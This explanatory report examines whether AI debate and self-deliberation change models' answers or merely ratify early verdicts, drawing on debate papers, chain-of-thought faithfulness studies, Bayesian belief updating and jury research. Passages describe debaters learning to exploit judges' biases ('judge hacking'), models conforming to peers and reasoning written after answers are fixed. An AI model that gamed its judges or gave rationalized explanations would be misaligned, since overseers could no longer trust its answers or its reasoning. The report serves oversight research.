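# Whether AI Debate and Deliberation Change Minds or Ratify Early Verdicts

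## How AI systems debate and deliberate

AI debate and deliberation are ways to get an answer from language models, the programs behind chatbots, through arguments instead of in a single step. Several models may compare answers, two models may argue opposite sides before a judge, or one model may write out its reasoning before it answers. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, distinguishes two purposes. In debate for answer generation, models revise one another's work to reach a better answer. In debate for oversight, a judge uses competing arguments to assess answers that the judge might be unable to produce or check alone. Both purposes depend on the arguments affecting the conclusion. But a model, group or judge may already have an answer at the start, called an early verdict, and the arguments may only supply reasons for it.

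A school word problem shows how the methods differ. A chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. How many gems does it hold? There are 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, so the answer is 595.

### Multi-agent debate

In multi-agent debate, several models, often copies of the same one, answer a question, read one another's answers and reasons, and answer again. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method and illustrated it with two copies of a model working on the gem problem.

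At the start, each copy of the model sees only the question. Their answers can still differ because a language model chooses its words partly at random. Agent 1 sets up the algebra badly, tries values for the unknown and gets 225. Agent 2 gets 595. A program then pastes each agent's reply into a message to the other and asks for an updated response. Agent 1 now has the right number of rubies but wrongly subtracts 35 from the number of emeralds and gets 560. Agent 2 stays at 595. After one more exchange, both agents answer 595.

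In its last message, Agent 1 agrees with the agent that found 140 rubies and 595 gems and gives 595 as the answer, but shows no new arithmetic. Agent 1 may have followed the calculation and found its own mistake, or it may have adopted its peer's number. The text doesn't show which. Agent 2's final answer was the same as its first.

The instructions slightly encourage models to defer to each other. In one prompt, Du and colleagues asked for an update "based off the opinion of other agents", and in another they offered that opinion "as additional advice". They varied such wording on purpose, to control how much a model trusted its own output over that of other agents.

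Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, set the procedure down formally. There are $N$ agents and $T$ rounds of debate. At round 0 each agent $i$ answers the question $x$ independently, giving $y_{i,0}$. At every later round $t$ it produces

$$y_{i,t} = \mathcal{D}(x;\, \mathcal{R}_i^{(t)}),$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ stands for one round of debate and $\mathcal{R}_i^{(t)}$ is the set of responses from round $t-1$ that the agent can see, its own included. All agents update at the same time. After the last round a voting rule, typically majority voting, returns the most frequent answer among $y_{1,T}, \dots, y_{N,T}$. Designs differ mainly in who sees whom: every agent may read every other, each may read only a few neighbours, or a central agent may merge the replies and write the updated response.

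If $T$ is zero, the agents vote without debating. Every standard multi-agent debate starts with this vote, because the protocol first collects an answer from each agent. Researchers can therefore compare the opening vote with the final one without running anything extra. But it also means that each agent has already committed to an answer and written a defence of it before it reads anyone else's.

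### Judged debate

In judged debate, someone outside the argument makes the decision. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, proposed it as a way for people to supervise AI systems on questions too hard to judge directly. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the question, answers and statements and picks the winner, and one agent's gain is the other's loss.

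Irving and colleagues give the example of two debaters advising a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. Irving and colleagues' hopes for debate depend on the claim that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie, and they treat this claim as something to test in each setting.

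In the "AI safety via debate" proposal, the debate is meant to change only the judge's mind. If Alice, an agent arguing for a vacation in Alaska, switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses. Irving and colleagues concede that this is unlike a human discussion in which both sides learn. They plan to use debates mainly for training. Once the agents have learned to give answers that withstand an opponent's objections, the system can return an opening answer without running the debate.

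Irving and colleagues let the agents choose which answers to defend. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues instead assigned each debater an answer. They also gave the debaters a story that the judge could not read, to simulate the gap in ability between a strong AI system and its supervisor.

Under these rules, the judge in the gem problem would see the question "How many gems were in the chest?" and two candidate answers, 595 and 560, but not the numbers of diamonds, rubies and emeralds. Both debaters see the whole problem. One must argue for 595 and the other for 560, regardless of what each would have answered on its own. In each of three rounds, both write up to 150 words at the same time, having read only the earlier rounds. Each has a private scratchpad. Each can quote from the problem, and a tool marks the quotation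 as verified if it matches the text. The debater for 595 can therefore show the judge the sentence about the emeralds, and the debater for 560 has to explain it away. The judge then reads the transcript and chooses an answer. When the judge was a model, Khan and colleagues ran every judgment twice, with the debaters' order swapped, because the order can bias model judges.

They also ran two variants, interactive debate and consultancy. In interactive debate, the judge can question the debaters after each round. In consultancy, a single model argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong in half the runs, and the judge questions it. Consultancy is the usual baseline for debate because it shows how a judge decides when nobody contradicts the advocate.

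### Self-deliberation

One model can also deliberate alone. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put worked examples before the question, eight for most of their arithmetic tests, each with its intermediate steps written out. The model then writes out its own steps in the same way. For the gem problem, it would write that 35 fewer than 175 is 140, that twice 140 is 280, that the three numbers add up to 595, and that the answer is 595. Newer reasoning models write such steps without examples because their developers trained them to. In another version, which Du and colleagues call reflection, the model is asked to criticise its first answer and then answer again.

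A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece can depend on everything before it. Reasoning steps can therefore shape the answer only if they come before it, and even then they may not. Wei and colleagues hoped that a chain of thought would give "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", suggesting how it might have reached its answer, but they added that fully characterising the computations behind an answer remained an open question.

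Majority voting works with a single model too. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 separate chains of thought for each question, discarded the reasoning and counted the final answers. If the $m$ samples end in the answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$, the method returns

$$\arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a),$$

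which is simply the answer that occurs most often. The idea is that sound lines of reasoning tend to meet at the same answer, while mistakes scatter. The method needs answers that a program can match and count, so it suits multiple-choice and arithmetic questions better than essays. None of the 40 chains has access to any other, which makes it a natural comparison for debate: it has the many attempts without the exchange.

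### Where an early verdict can sit

Multi-agent debate records each agent's early verdict as its answer at round 0. In the gem example, agent 2 answered 595 before it had read anything from its peer.

In judged debate, the early verdict that matters is the judge's, but the basic protocol does not record it. Irving and colleagues asked whether any argument could change a judge's mind when the opposing debater opens with a falsehood the judge already believes. People are prone to belief bias, the habit of rating an argument by whether its conclusion fits what they already think. Khan and colleagues had some judges answer after seeing only the question and the candidate answers, which indicates how such judges do on average but not what a given judge thought before a given debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026)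 had each judge pick one of two statements and rate their confidence from 0 to 100, both before and after reading the debate. The debaters did not learn the judge's first choice or rating.

Debaters can also have their own views. When experimenters assign the sides, a debater may spend three rounds arguing against the answer it would have given, so its arguments don't show which answer it favors.

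An early verdict is hardest to see in a single model, because it may exist before the model has written anything. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) ask whether a reasoning model decides before or after it thinks. Researchers look for the answer in the model's activations, the numbers that pass through its network as it processes text. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), for example, describes a probe that tries to predict the model's final answer from the activations at the colon of "Let's think step by step:". *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) applies the same kind of test to an open-weight model, one whose internals anyone can inspect. The problem can also arise in the other two protocols, because a debater's first answer and a model judge's ruling may each come with a chain of thought.

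### What depends on the answer

Agreement between models is useful evidence when they reached their answers separately. Suppose two models each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70 percent of the time, with independent errors. Both are right in 49 percent of cases and both are wrong in 9 percent, so when they agree they are right 49 times out of 58, or about 84 percent of the time. If the second model just copies the first, they always agree and are right only 70 percent of the time. Models with similar training share many errors, so even without copying, agreement adds less than this 14-point gain. A debate that ends in the early verdict whatever anyone argues adds no confirmation beyond the opening answers. If some models went along with the rest, the final consensus makes the answer look better supported than it is.

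Commercial products differ in whether their models discuss a question before answering it. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026) describes Microsoft's Council feature, in which an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model each write a complete report separately and a third model summarizes for the user where the two agree and diverge. Any agreement between the reports therefore arose without discussion. The developer documentation for xAI's *Multi Agent*, updated in November 2026, describes 4 or 16 agents that "discuss and collaborate" before a leader agent writes the answer. By default, the user receives only the leader's response and tool calls, so they cannot tell whether the agents agreed from the start, came to agree for good reasons, or never agreed.

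A full transcript would not settle the matter either because, as Qian notes, the explanations that models generate need not reveal what influenced their responses. This is the more serious problem for oversight. A supervisor reads the arguments to learn whether to trust the answer, and perhaps the system's later answers too. If the arguments played no part in producing the answer, the supervisor can learn whether they are sound by checking them carefully, but will learn very little about how the system will behave next time.

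Researchers have begun to train models on the outcomes of judged debates. If judges rule as they would have without the debate, this training rewards debaters for matching what judges already believe. Carro and colleagues warn that advanced systems may learn to exploit their judges' biases, a failure researchers call judge hacking.

Debate also costs more than a vote. A vote among $N$ agents takes $N$ responses, while a debate of $T$ rounds takes $N(T+1)$, so five agents debating for two rounds write fifteen responses instead of five. The later prompts are also longer because they include the other agents' replies. xAI charges for every token, or fragment of text, that any of its agents reads or writes. If the debate returns the same answer as the opening vote, the user has paid for the extra rounds and gained nothing from them.

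### The jury as a precedent

Researchers have studied the same question longest in juries. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 206 studies of deliberating juries, real and simulated, published between 1955 and 1999. The first major project began at the University of Chicago in the 1950s. According to the magazine Inside Story, a psychologist, a sociologist and a legal academic surveyed hundreds of judges and thousands of jurors. They also taped the deliberations of five juries, with the consent of the judges and lawyers but without the jurors' knowledge, and lawyers' groups protested when they found out. Juries deliberate in secret, and much of what researchers know comes from mock juries, in which volunteers hear a case and discuss it under observation. *Experimental Research on Jury Decision-Making* (MacCoun, 1989) focused on such experiments.

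A jury trial shares features with each AI protocol. As in judged debate, two advocates argue assigned sides before people who did not witness the events. Irving and colleagues suggested studying when legal argument does and does not lead to the truth. Each juror weighs the evidence privately during the trial, a phase MacCoun separates from the deliberation that follows. Then, in a closed room, the jurors compare their views, much as the agents do in multi-agent debate.

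The comparison between juries and AI debate has limits. Jurors are twelve different people, while the agents in a debate can be copies of one model. Jurors have usually heard hours or days of evidence before anyone asks for their view. Researchers can easily rerun a model's debate with one argument removed, but they can't do this with a real jury. Juries can also choose when to vote, which agents in standard multi-agent debate cannot. Some juries vote as soon as they sit down, and others go through the evidence first.

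## What counts as changing a mind

Comparing a debate's first and last verdicts is less informative than it seems, because an answer can change for no good reason or stay the same after fair consideration of the arguments.

A flip is any change of answer, whatever the cause. Updating is a change in answer or confidence caused by the content of evidence or arguments. A transcript alone can show a flip but not updating, because identifying an update requires knowing what caused the change.

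### Flips, updates and steady answers

A model can flip, or change its answer, without hearing any outside argument. For example, it might answer 595 to the gem problem, then 560 when someone asks again and adds nothing. Such flips are common. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 4,900 multiple-choice questions to five copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o and kept the questions on which the copies disagreed. When each copy reconsidered those questions without seeing any other copy's answer, it changed its answer 37 percent of the time. The rate also depends on how the request is worded. On a set of graduate-level science questions, 8.8 percent of answers changed when the instruction was just to answer again, and 16.7 percent when it was to reconsider.

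A reflection control is a run in which a model reconsiders its answer alone, and flips in a debate mean little without one. Flips in the control are not all noise, though, because a model that rereads a problem may find its own mistake and change its answer through new reasoning. Hao and colleagues counted 1,923 changes in their control, of which 727 went from wrong to right, 452 from right to wrong, and the rest from one wrong answer to another.

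In the opposite case, a model keeps its answer but loses confidence. For example, it stays at 595 after a peer objects, but its confidence drops from 95 to 70 percent. If the objection caused the drop, the model has updated without flipping. Qian found something like this in debates on opinion questions. In 46 of 55 cases, the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B most often rated its own earlier statement "mostly agree" instead of "completely agree" after a peer's pushback. Neutral filler of the same length lowered the endorsement less. The probability of the option the model had chosen hardly moved, so a count of flips would not have shown the change.

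Conformity means adopting an answer because others hold it, not because of their reasons. Hao and colleagues isolated it by showing each copy only its peers' answers. Among the 3,277 cases in which a copy had kept its answer when reconsidering alone, it switched to a peer's answer in 960, or 29.3 percent. In another 487 cases, it switched only when it could also read the peers' reasoning. Those 487 are the best candidates for updating, but the reasoning's length or confident tone, rather than its content, may have caused some of the switches. In 166 of the 487, the copy gave up a right answer for a wrong one, and in 146 it did the reverse.

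Conformity can be sensible. Suppose a reasoner is 60 percent sure of answer B, and a peer who is right 70 percent of the time on such two-option questions answers A without giving a reason. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives

$$P(B \mid \text{peer answers A}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.6}{0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.4} \approx 0.39,$$

so the reasoner should switch. Psychologists distinguish going along with a group to fit in from treating its answers as information about the truth. Both count as conformity here, because in neither case do the peers' arguments matter. A bare vote would have supplied the same information. Shared errors would make a copy's answer worth less than the 70 percent suggests.

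Now suppose a model answers 595 and then reads a weak objection, that the number of emeralds should also drop by 35. The model rechecks the problem, sees that the 35 applies only to the rubies, and correctly stays at 595. Its first and last answers are the same as those of a model that never considered the objection. The second case is ratification, meaning that the exchange ends in the early verdict and would have done so whatever arguments anyone made.

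### Reasons that come afterwards

Rationalization concerns the reasons for a verdict rather than the verdict itself. *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* (Schwitzgebel and Ellis, 2016) gives the example of Dana, who receives a $20 bill in change instead of a $1 bill. Dana wants to keep it and then finds reasons to do so: the seller is careless, last week's newspapers were wet, and everyone does the same. Schwitzgebel and Ellis hold that rationalization requires a distorting factor, such as self-interest, that first makes the conclusion attractive and then biases the search for support. A broader definition suits language models better because it doesn't require a theory of a model's motives: rationalization is producing reasons after the answer is settled, when those reasons played no part in settling it.

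A reason found after reaching a conclusion is not necessarily a rationalization. When the philosopher Schwitzgebel (2015) proposed a definition in *A Theory of Rationalization*, a reader objected that a scientist may accept a theory first and find good evidence for it later. Schwitzgebel replied that once the scientist finds the new evidence compelling, it helps sustain the belief. The same goes for a model that guesses 595 and then does the arithmetic. If the model would have dropped 595 had the arithmetic given a different result, the arithmetic now sustains the answer.

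Rationalization and ratification can occur separately. A model may work out 595 correctly and then ignore every objection, good or bad. It ratifies its answer, but the reasons it gives are the ones that led to it. Another model may guess 595 and make up the steps afterward, yet still change its answer when a peer points out a real error.

### Why matching verdicts prove little

How often the last verdict matches the first does not by itself measure ratification, because strong evidence can produce both verdicts. If a camera filmed the defendant and the fingerprints match, twelve jurors may vote guilty before they discuss anything and again at the end, even though each listened carefully.

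A judge's final ruling can often match an earlier one that had no influence on it. Suppose a judge rules on a yes-or-no question, forgets the ruling entirely, and rules again after hearing the debate. If each ruling is right 90 percent of the time and the errors are independent, both are right in 81 percent of cases and both are wrong in 1 percent, so they match in 82 percent. If each is right 95 percent of the time, they match in 90.5 percent. A judge who weighs the debate fairly would therefore also produce high match rates on easy questions. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) similarly point out in *Martingale Score* that in a single example, it is hard to distinguish a justified update in line with an earlier belief from a biased one.

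A better test is whether the verdict would have differed if the arguments had differed in quality. Schwitzgebel (2007), in *What Is Rationalization*, defended a similar idea as an account of rationalization in moral thinking. On this account, a conclusion is suspect when the reasoning was bound to reach it "largely independently of the quality of the reasons". The thinker's motive matters less. For example, someone may start thinking about whether to ask a co-worker out because they hope the answer is yes, and still be ready to conclude that it is no. Someone else may sincerely want to judge a revolutionary act fairly, but be so enchanted by the revolution that they will accept almost any argument for it.

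With a model, an experimenter can run the test directly. The question and the early verdict stay fixed while the objection changes, and the weak objection should match the strong one in length and tone. The patterns to expect, in idealized form, are these:

| Behavior | Asked again alone | Weak objection from a peer | Strong objection from a peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating on reasons | keeps answer | keeps answer | changes answer |
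| Ratification | keeps answer | keeps answer | keeps answer |
| Conformity | keeps answer | changes answer | changes answer |
| Instability | often changes | often changes | often changes |

Only the strong objection separates updating from ratification. But there is no sound argument against 595, so a model that starts from 595 and never moves hasn't shown whether it is open to changing its mind. Experimenters need cases in which the early verdict is wrong, or in which the evidence could reasonably support either answer.

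The test also has exceptions. Schwitzgebel and Ellis offer two counterfactual tests: whether the person would have stayed as confident without the justifications they gave, and whether they would have found those justifications sufficient without the prior preference. They treat both as diagnostic, not as definitions. Even a strongly biased reasoner may give up a conclusion when no halfway plausible defence turns up, and a habitual rationalizer will sometimes hit on reasons that would convince anyone. In practice, ratification comes in degrees, so the useful thing to measure is how much the verdict depends on the quality of the arguments across many cases.

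Experimenters can also hold the evidence fixed and vary whether the model sees its own first answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then gave it advice from a fictitious second model with a stated accuracy. The prompt showed Gemma's first answer in half the conditions and hid it behind a placeholder in the other half. Gemma changed its answer in 32.5 percent of cases when the first answer was hidden and in 13.1 percent when it was visible. The question and the advice were the same, so the gap came from seeing the earlier choice. Kumaran and colleagues call any such change a "change of mind", but here it is called a flip.

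### How a rational belief should move

In probability theory, a rational reasoner's expected future belief equals its present belief. Testing a reasoner against this standard requires only its beliefs before and after deliberation, whereas the counterfactual test requires control over the arguments.

Take a claim $H$ to which a reasoner gives probability 0.6. It is about to receive a signal, say a witness's statement, that is right 80 percent of the time whether $H$ is true or false. The signal will favor $H$ with probability $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.56$, and count against it with probability 0.44. Bayes' rule gives the two possible later beliefs, called posteriors:

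$$P(H \mid \text{for}) = \frac{0.48}{0.56} \approx 0.857, \qquad P(H \mid \text{against}) = \frac{0.12}{0.44} \approx 0.273.$$

The reasoner's two possible updated beliefs, weighted by how likely each signal is, average $0.56 \times 0.857 + 0.44 \times 0.273 = 0.6$, which is its starting belief, or prior.

The numbers are not special. Write $p$ for the prior, and $q(s)$ for the posterior after signal $s$. Then

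$$\sum_s P(s)\,q(s) = \sum_s P(s)\,\frac{P(H \text{ and } s)}{P(s)} = \sum_s P(H \text{ and } s) = p.$$

This is called the martingale property of rational belief, because a martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains that a small chance of strong evidence one way must offset a large chance of weak evidence the other way. In the example, belief rises by 0.257 with probability 0.56 and falls by 0.327 with probability 0.44, and each change multiplied by its probability is about 0.144. People who expect a debate to make them, on average, surer of their view should already be surer of it.

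Under this property, the prior alone cannot predict the average change in belief, counting the size of each move. He and colleagues, who base a measure called the Martingale Score on it, describe it informally as meaning that the direction of an update should not be predictable. Taken literally, that is too strong, because the belief in the example is more likely to rise than to fall.

### Drift toward the truth

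An observer who knows that $H$ is true, however, expects the favorable signal 80 percent of the time, and so expects the reasoner's posterior to average $0.8 \times 0.857 + 0.2 \times 0.273 \approx 0.74$. If $H$ is false, the average is 0.39. Someone who doesn't know whether $H$ is true weights the two averages by 0.6 and 0.4 and gets back to 0.6.

Hart and Rinott (2020), in *Posterior Probabilities*, tell this as a story about Alice, who is uncertain, and Carroll, who knows the answer and predicts what Alice will come to think. When $H$ is true, each signal's probability is $P(s \mid H) = P(s)\,q(s)/p$, so signals that raise Alice's belief turn up more often than Alice expects. The average posterior is then

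$$E[q \mid H] = \frac{E[q^2]}{p} = p + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{p}.$$

A variance can't be negative, so the average rises unless the signal is useless. In the example the variance is 0.084, so the average rises to $0.6 + 0.084/0.6 = 0.74$.

A rational reasoner's beliefs drift toward the truth only on average. Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, describe someone who assigns a probability of 0.1 to a die being loaded so that it lands on five one time in five instead of one in six. If the die is loaded, four throws in five still show another number, which lowers that probability to 0.096. A five raises it to 0.118, and the average after one throw is 0.1006. A perfectly rational reasoner therefore moves away from the truth on most throws in this example, so a single update in the wrong direction doesn't show that a reasoner is irrational.

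Researchers who test models against the martingale property have to keep the two averages separate. On questions whose answer is yes, average belief should rise, so a rise there is not a sign of bias. They also have to consider the model's priors, because the property concerns the reasoner's own expectations, and data will match those only if the priors are accurate. If a model starts with 90 percent confidence in claims that are true 60 percent of the time and then updates correctly on the 80-percent signal, its average belief falls from 0.90 to 0.85. An outsider could predict the fall, but its cause is the model's initial overconfidence, not its response to evidence.

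Distrust of the source can also cause violations. In the model in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026), every violation takes one of three forms: average beliefs drift toward the same side regardless of the prior, extreme priors become more extreme, or extreme priors become more moderate. A juror who grows surer of a strong first impression regardless of what the others say fits the second form.

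A juror who never updates satisfies the martingale property, since a belief fixed at 0.6 has an expected future value of 0.6. Passing this test therefore does not prove that a juror is open-minded. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derive a further consequence of the property: the amount a rational person's beliefs move must on average equal the amount of uncertainty they lose. This second test can identify people who keep changing their minds without becoming surer. In a data set of several thousand forecasters of geopolitical events, beliefs moved 20 percent more than the rule allows. The juror who never updates passes this test too, because their beliefs do not move and they lose no uncertainty. Scoring beliefs against the truth does reveal the problem, since this juror's belief stays at 0.6 in cases where a responsive juror's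 would average 0.74.

All of this assumes that the reasoner receives new evidence, and a model writing a chain of thought receives none. An ideal reasoner would already have drawn every conclusion from what it knew, so its belief would not change. But a real model may not have the sum of 175, 140 and 280 available until it writes out the calculation, so the result works much like new evidence. He and colleagues therefore treat the start of a model's output as its prior and the end as its posterior. That seems a fair extension. If a model's reasoning reliably raises its confidence in whichever answer it favored at the start, the reasoning is adding confidence without adding information.

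### What "belief" means for a model

A model's "belief" can mean the answer and confidence it states, the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, or something in its internal activity. These can disagree, and some philosophers doubt that any of them is really a belief. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that if models have implicit beliefs at all, those beliefs are about statistical correlations between tokens, because training only teaches models to predict tokens. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, think such arguments confuse the goal of training with the means of reaching it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth in some domains, and a model might likewise track the truth as a way of predicting text.

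Economists measure people's beliefs by offering them bets. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model can't collect its winnings and may not care about money. They would instead look inside the model, and they count an internal representation as belief-like to the degree that it is accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects and used by the model to produce its output. The last criterion matters in the search for early verdicts. A probe may predict the final answer from activations before any reasoning appears, but that doesn't show that the model uses what the probe found.

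Outputs may be enough for many purposes. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single hidden number per case could explain a model's responses to 16 prompts, some requesting a probability and others a decision or a bet. The cases concerned kidney-disease screening, games of Werewolf (in which players try to identify a hidden enemy) and the results of social science experiments. For highly capable models, the number inferred from some of the responses ranked the held-out responses correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time. Weaker models were much less consistent. In the best models, just asking for a probability recovered over 90 percent of the predictive power of the full estimate.

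Other researchers trust stated probabilities less. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites work suggesting that the probabilities models report violate basic axioms. Because they consider models' own confidence scores poorly calibrated, He and colleagues had a second model rate the confidence expressed in the text. These researchers disagree less than they seem to with those who trust stated probabilities, because a stated 90 percent may be a poor guide to whether the model is right but still an excellent guide to how it will bet. Which property matters depends on the experiment. Kumaran and colleagues rescaled the probabilities of the tokens "a" and "b" to fit how often the model was right, then used the results as its confidence.

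Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's belief depends partly on the run. They sampled several stretches of reasoning about the same case and asked for a probability repeatedly after each one. About half the variation in the reported probabilities came from which stretch the model had written. An early verdict from one run may therefore differ from what the same model would conclude in another, so a before-and-after comparison has to follow the same run or average over many.

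From here on, a model's belief means the answer and confidence that its outputs express at a given point in a given run. The word does not imply understanding or experience. Confidence may come from a stated number, token probabilities or a second model's rating, and this report names the method each time because it matters. An internal signal, meaning what a probe reads from activations, counts as evidence of a belief only if an experiment has shown that changing the signal changes the answer.

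## How far a jury's first vote settles its verdict

The idea that jury deliberation hardly matters comes from *The American Jury* (1966), the best-known book of the Chicago project, by Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel. They compared the jury's verdict in about 3,500 trials with the one the judge would have given. They also interviewed jurors from 225 trials to reconstruct each jury's first ballot. Devine and colleagues report that the side with the most votes on that ballot won more than 90 percent of the time. Kalven and Zeisel likened deliberation to developing a photograph, which "brings out the picture, but the outcome is pre-determined".

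This implies that juries ratify their early verdicts, but ballot counts show only where juries start and end, not whether other arguments would have changed the verdict. Kalven and Zeisel also acknowledged that the minority persuades the majority in about one case in ten, and that these "may be cases of special importance". An early review, *Jury Research in America*, cited the 90 percent figure alongside the broader claim that most jurors do not change their opinions in the jury room.

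### What the 90 percent figure leaves out

Devine and colleagues pooled about 25 studies that compared jurors' opinions at the start of deliberation with the jury's verdict. Most were experiments with mock juries. The results for juries of six, which make up most of the data, were:

| Opening split (guilty–not guilty) | Juries | Convicted | Acquitted | Hung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–0 | 52 | 98% | 0% | 2% |
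| 5–1 | 164 | 83% | 3% | 14% |
| 4–2 | 365 | 45% | 20% | 35% |
| 3–3 | 447 | 15% | 52% | 33% |
| 2–4 | 344 | 3% | 79% | 17% |
| 1–5 | 193 | 1% | 92% | 7% |
| 0–6 | 97 | 0% | 98% | 2% |

How often the initial majority wins depends heavily on whether hung juries, which cannot agree on a verdict, are counted. In the data, 1,255 juries of six or twelve started with a majority that fell short of unanimity. The majority won in 866 of them (69 percent) and lost in 99, and the other 290 hung. Among the juries that reached a verdict, the majority won 90 percent of the time. The gap should be smaller in real courts, because real juries hang less often. Hans, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, in *The Hung Jury* (2003), put the average at 6.2 percent of trials in large urban state courts.

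A bare majority on the first vote is a poor guide to the verdict. Of the 24 twelve-person juries that started at 7 to 5 for conviction, two convicted, five acquitted and 17 hung. As a rule of thumb, Devine and colleagues suggest that a jury of twelve will probably convict if ten or more jurors favor conviction at the start and probably acquit if seven or fewer do. With eight or nine, the verdict is close to a toss-up.

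As these thresholds suggest, majorities for acquittal get their verdict more often than majorities for conviction. MacCoun and Kerr (1988) combined 12 studies and found that two-thirds majorities for acquittal did so 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for conviction. The results for conviction also varied far more across studies, from 0 to 100 percent, while those for acquittal ranged from 91 to 100 percent. Something besides the size of the opening majority must therefore affect the verdict.

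Bornstein and Greene (2011), in a later review also called *Jury Decision Making*, link the tilt toward acquittal to jurors' discussion of the standard of proof. A criminal jury may convict only if it is convinced of guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, so a juror who favors acquittal only has to raise a doubt, while one who favors conviction has to remove it. If this is the explanation, discussion does change verdicts, but mostly toward acquittal and perhaps in a way that depends little on the particular case.

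Real juries may not share this tilt. Only 15 percent of the evenly split juries of six in the table convicted. Half of Kalven and Zeisel's ten evenly split juries convicted, as did 71 percent of the 24 in Sandys and Dillehay's (1995) later study of real felony juries. These samples are small, but their conviction rates are much higher than those in the laboratory. Mock jurors know that nobody will go to prison or go free because of their vote, and the typical experiment gives them 30 minutes to agree.

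### What jurors in real trials reported

Much better data on real juries come from a survey that the US National Center for State Courts ran in 2000 and 2001 to find out why juries hang. Court staff in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, D.C., gave questionnaires to jurors in felony cases, and 92 percent responded. In *A Jury of One*, Waters and Hans (2009) used the answers of 3,497 jurors to study when jurors formed their opinions and when they changed them.

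Only 9 percent of jurors said they began to lean toward one side during the opening statements. Another 53 percent began to lean while they heard the evidence, and 20 percent did not lean until deliberation. Most jurors, 62 percent, changed their minds at least once during the case. Deliberation was the most common time for a change, reported by 24 percent, followed by the prosecution's testimony, reported by 18 percent.

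The first ballot still predicted the verdict well. Juries convicted 89 percent of the time when a substantial majority, such as eight of twelve, first voted to convict, and acquitted 87 percent of the time when a majority of that size first voted to acquit. Of the juries closely split on the first ballot, 80 percent convicted or acquitted by the final vote. Those juries had hardly any early verdict to ratify, so they had to reach a verdict through deliberation, whether by argument or pressure.

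Hans and colleagues counted reversals in the same survey. Of 89 juries with a strong majority for conviction, 11 acquitted, and of 71 with a strong majority for acquittal, 3 convicted. Only two of these juries hung, so at least 66 of the 71, or 93 percent, must have acquitted. Waters and Hans give 87 percent, so the two articles must have sorted some juries differently. On either count, strong majorities usually won, and reversals were uncommon but not extremely rare.

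A quarter of jurors can change their minds during deliberation even when the first majority wins. If a jury starts at 9 to 3 and ends unanimous for the majority, three of its twelve members, or 25 percent, have changed their votes. A jury that has to be unanimous can't reach a verdict from that start without such changes. The survey's finding that a quarter of jurors change their minds is therefore consistent with Kalven and Zeisel's finding that the first majority nearly always wins, and even with the early review's statement that most jurors keep their opinions in the jury room. The vote counts don't show why the three jurors moved. They may have heard a good argument, or they may have got tired of being outnumbered.

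### Jurors who went along

The survey asked each juror what the verdict would have been "if it were entirely up to you as a one-person jury", which helps to separate persuasion from conformity. According to Waters and Hans's tables, 351 of the 3,497 jurors, or 10 percent, would have decided against their jury's verdict. In 38 percent of juries at least one member disagreed with the outcome, and most often only one or two did. Other ways of defining the jury's verdict raise the share of juries to 46 or 54 percent. Waters and Hans write in their abstract that over a third of jurors would privately have voted against their jury's decision, but their tables show that this is the share of juries with at least one such juror.

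Of the 351 dissenters, 82 held out and hung the jury, while 269 went along with a verdict they said they would not have reached alone. Those 269, about 8 percent of all jurors, seem to have conformed. They were less certain of their votes than jurors in the majority and found it harder to decide. They also rated their juries as less open-minded and less thorough in considering each member's point of view.

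Some of them may have had other reasons for their votes. Waters and Hans point out that jurors could have taken the question to be about their opinion before deliberation. A juror who favored acquittal at first but was persuaded to convict might then have answered "acquit". More than 40 percent of the 269 said they changed their minds during deliberation, compared with about 25 percent of other jurors. Jurors could also have read the question as letting them set aside the judge's instructions. As a group, the 269 thought the law in their case less fair than the majority did. A juror who votes guilty because the law requires it, despite wishing it didn't, hasn't necessarily given in to the other jurors.

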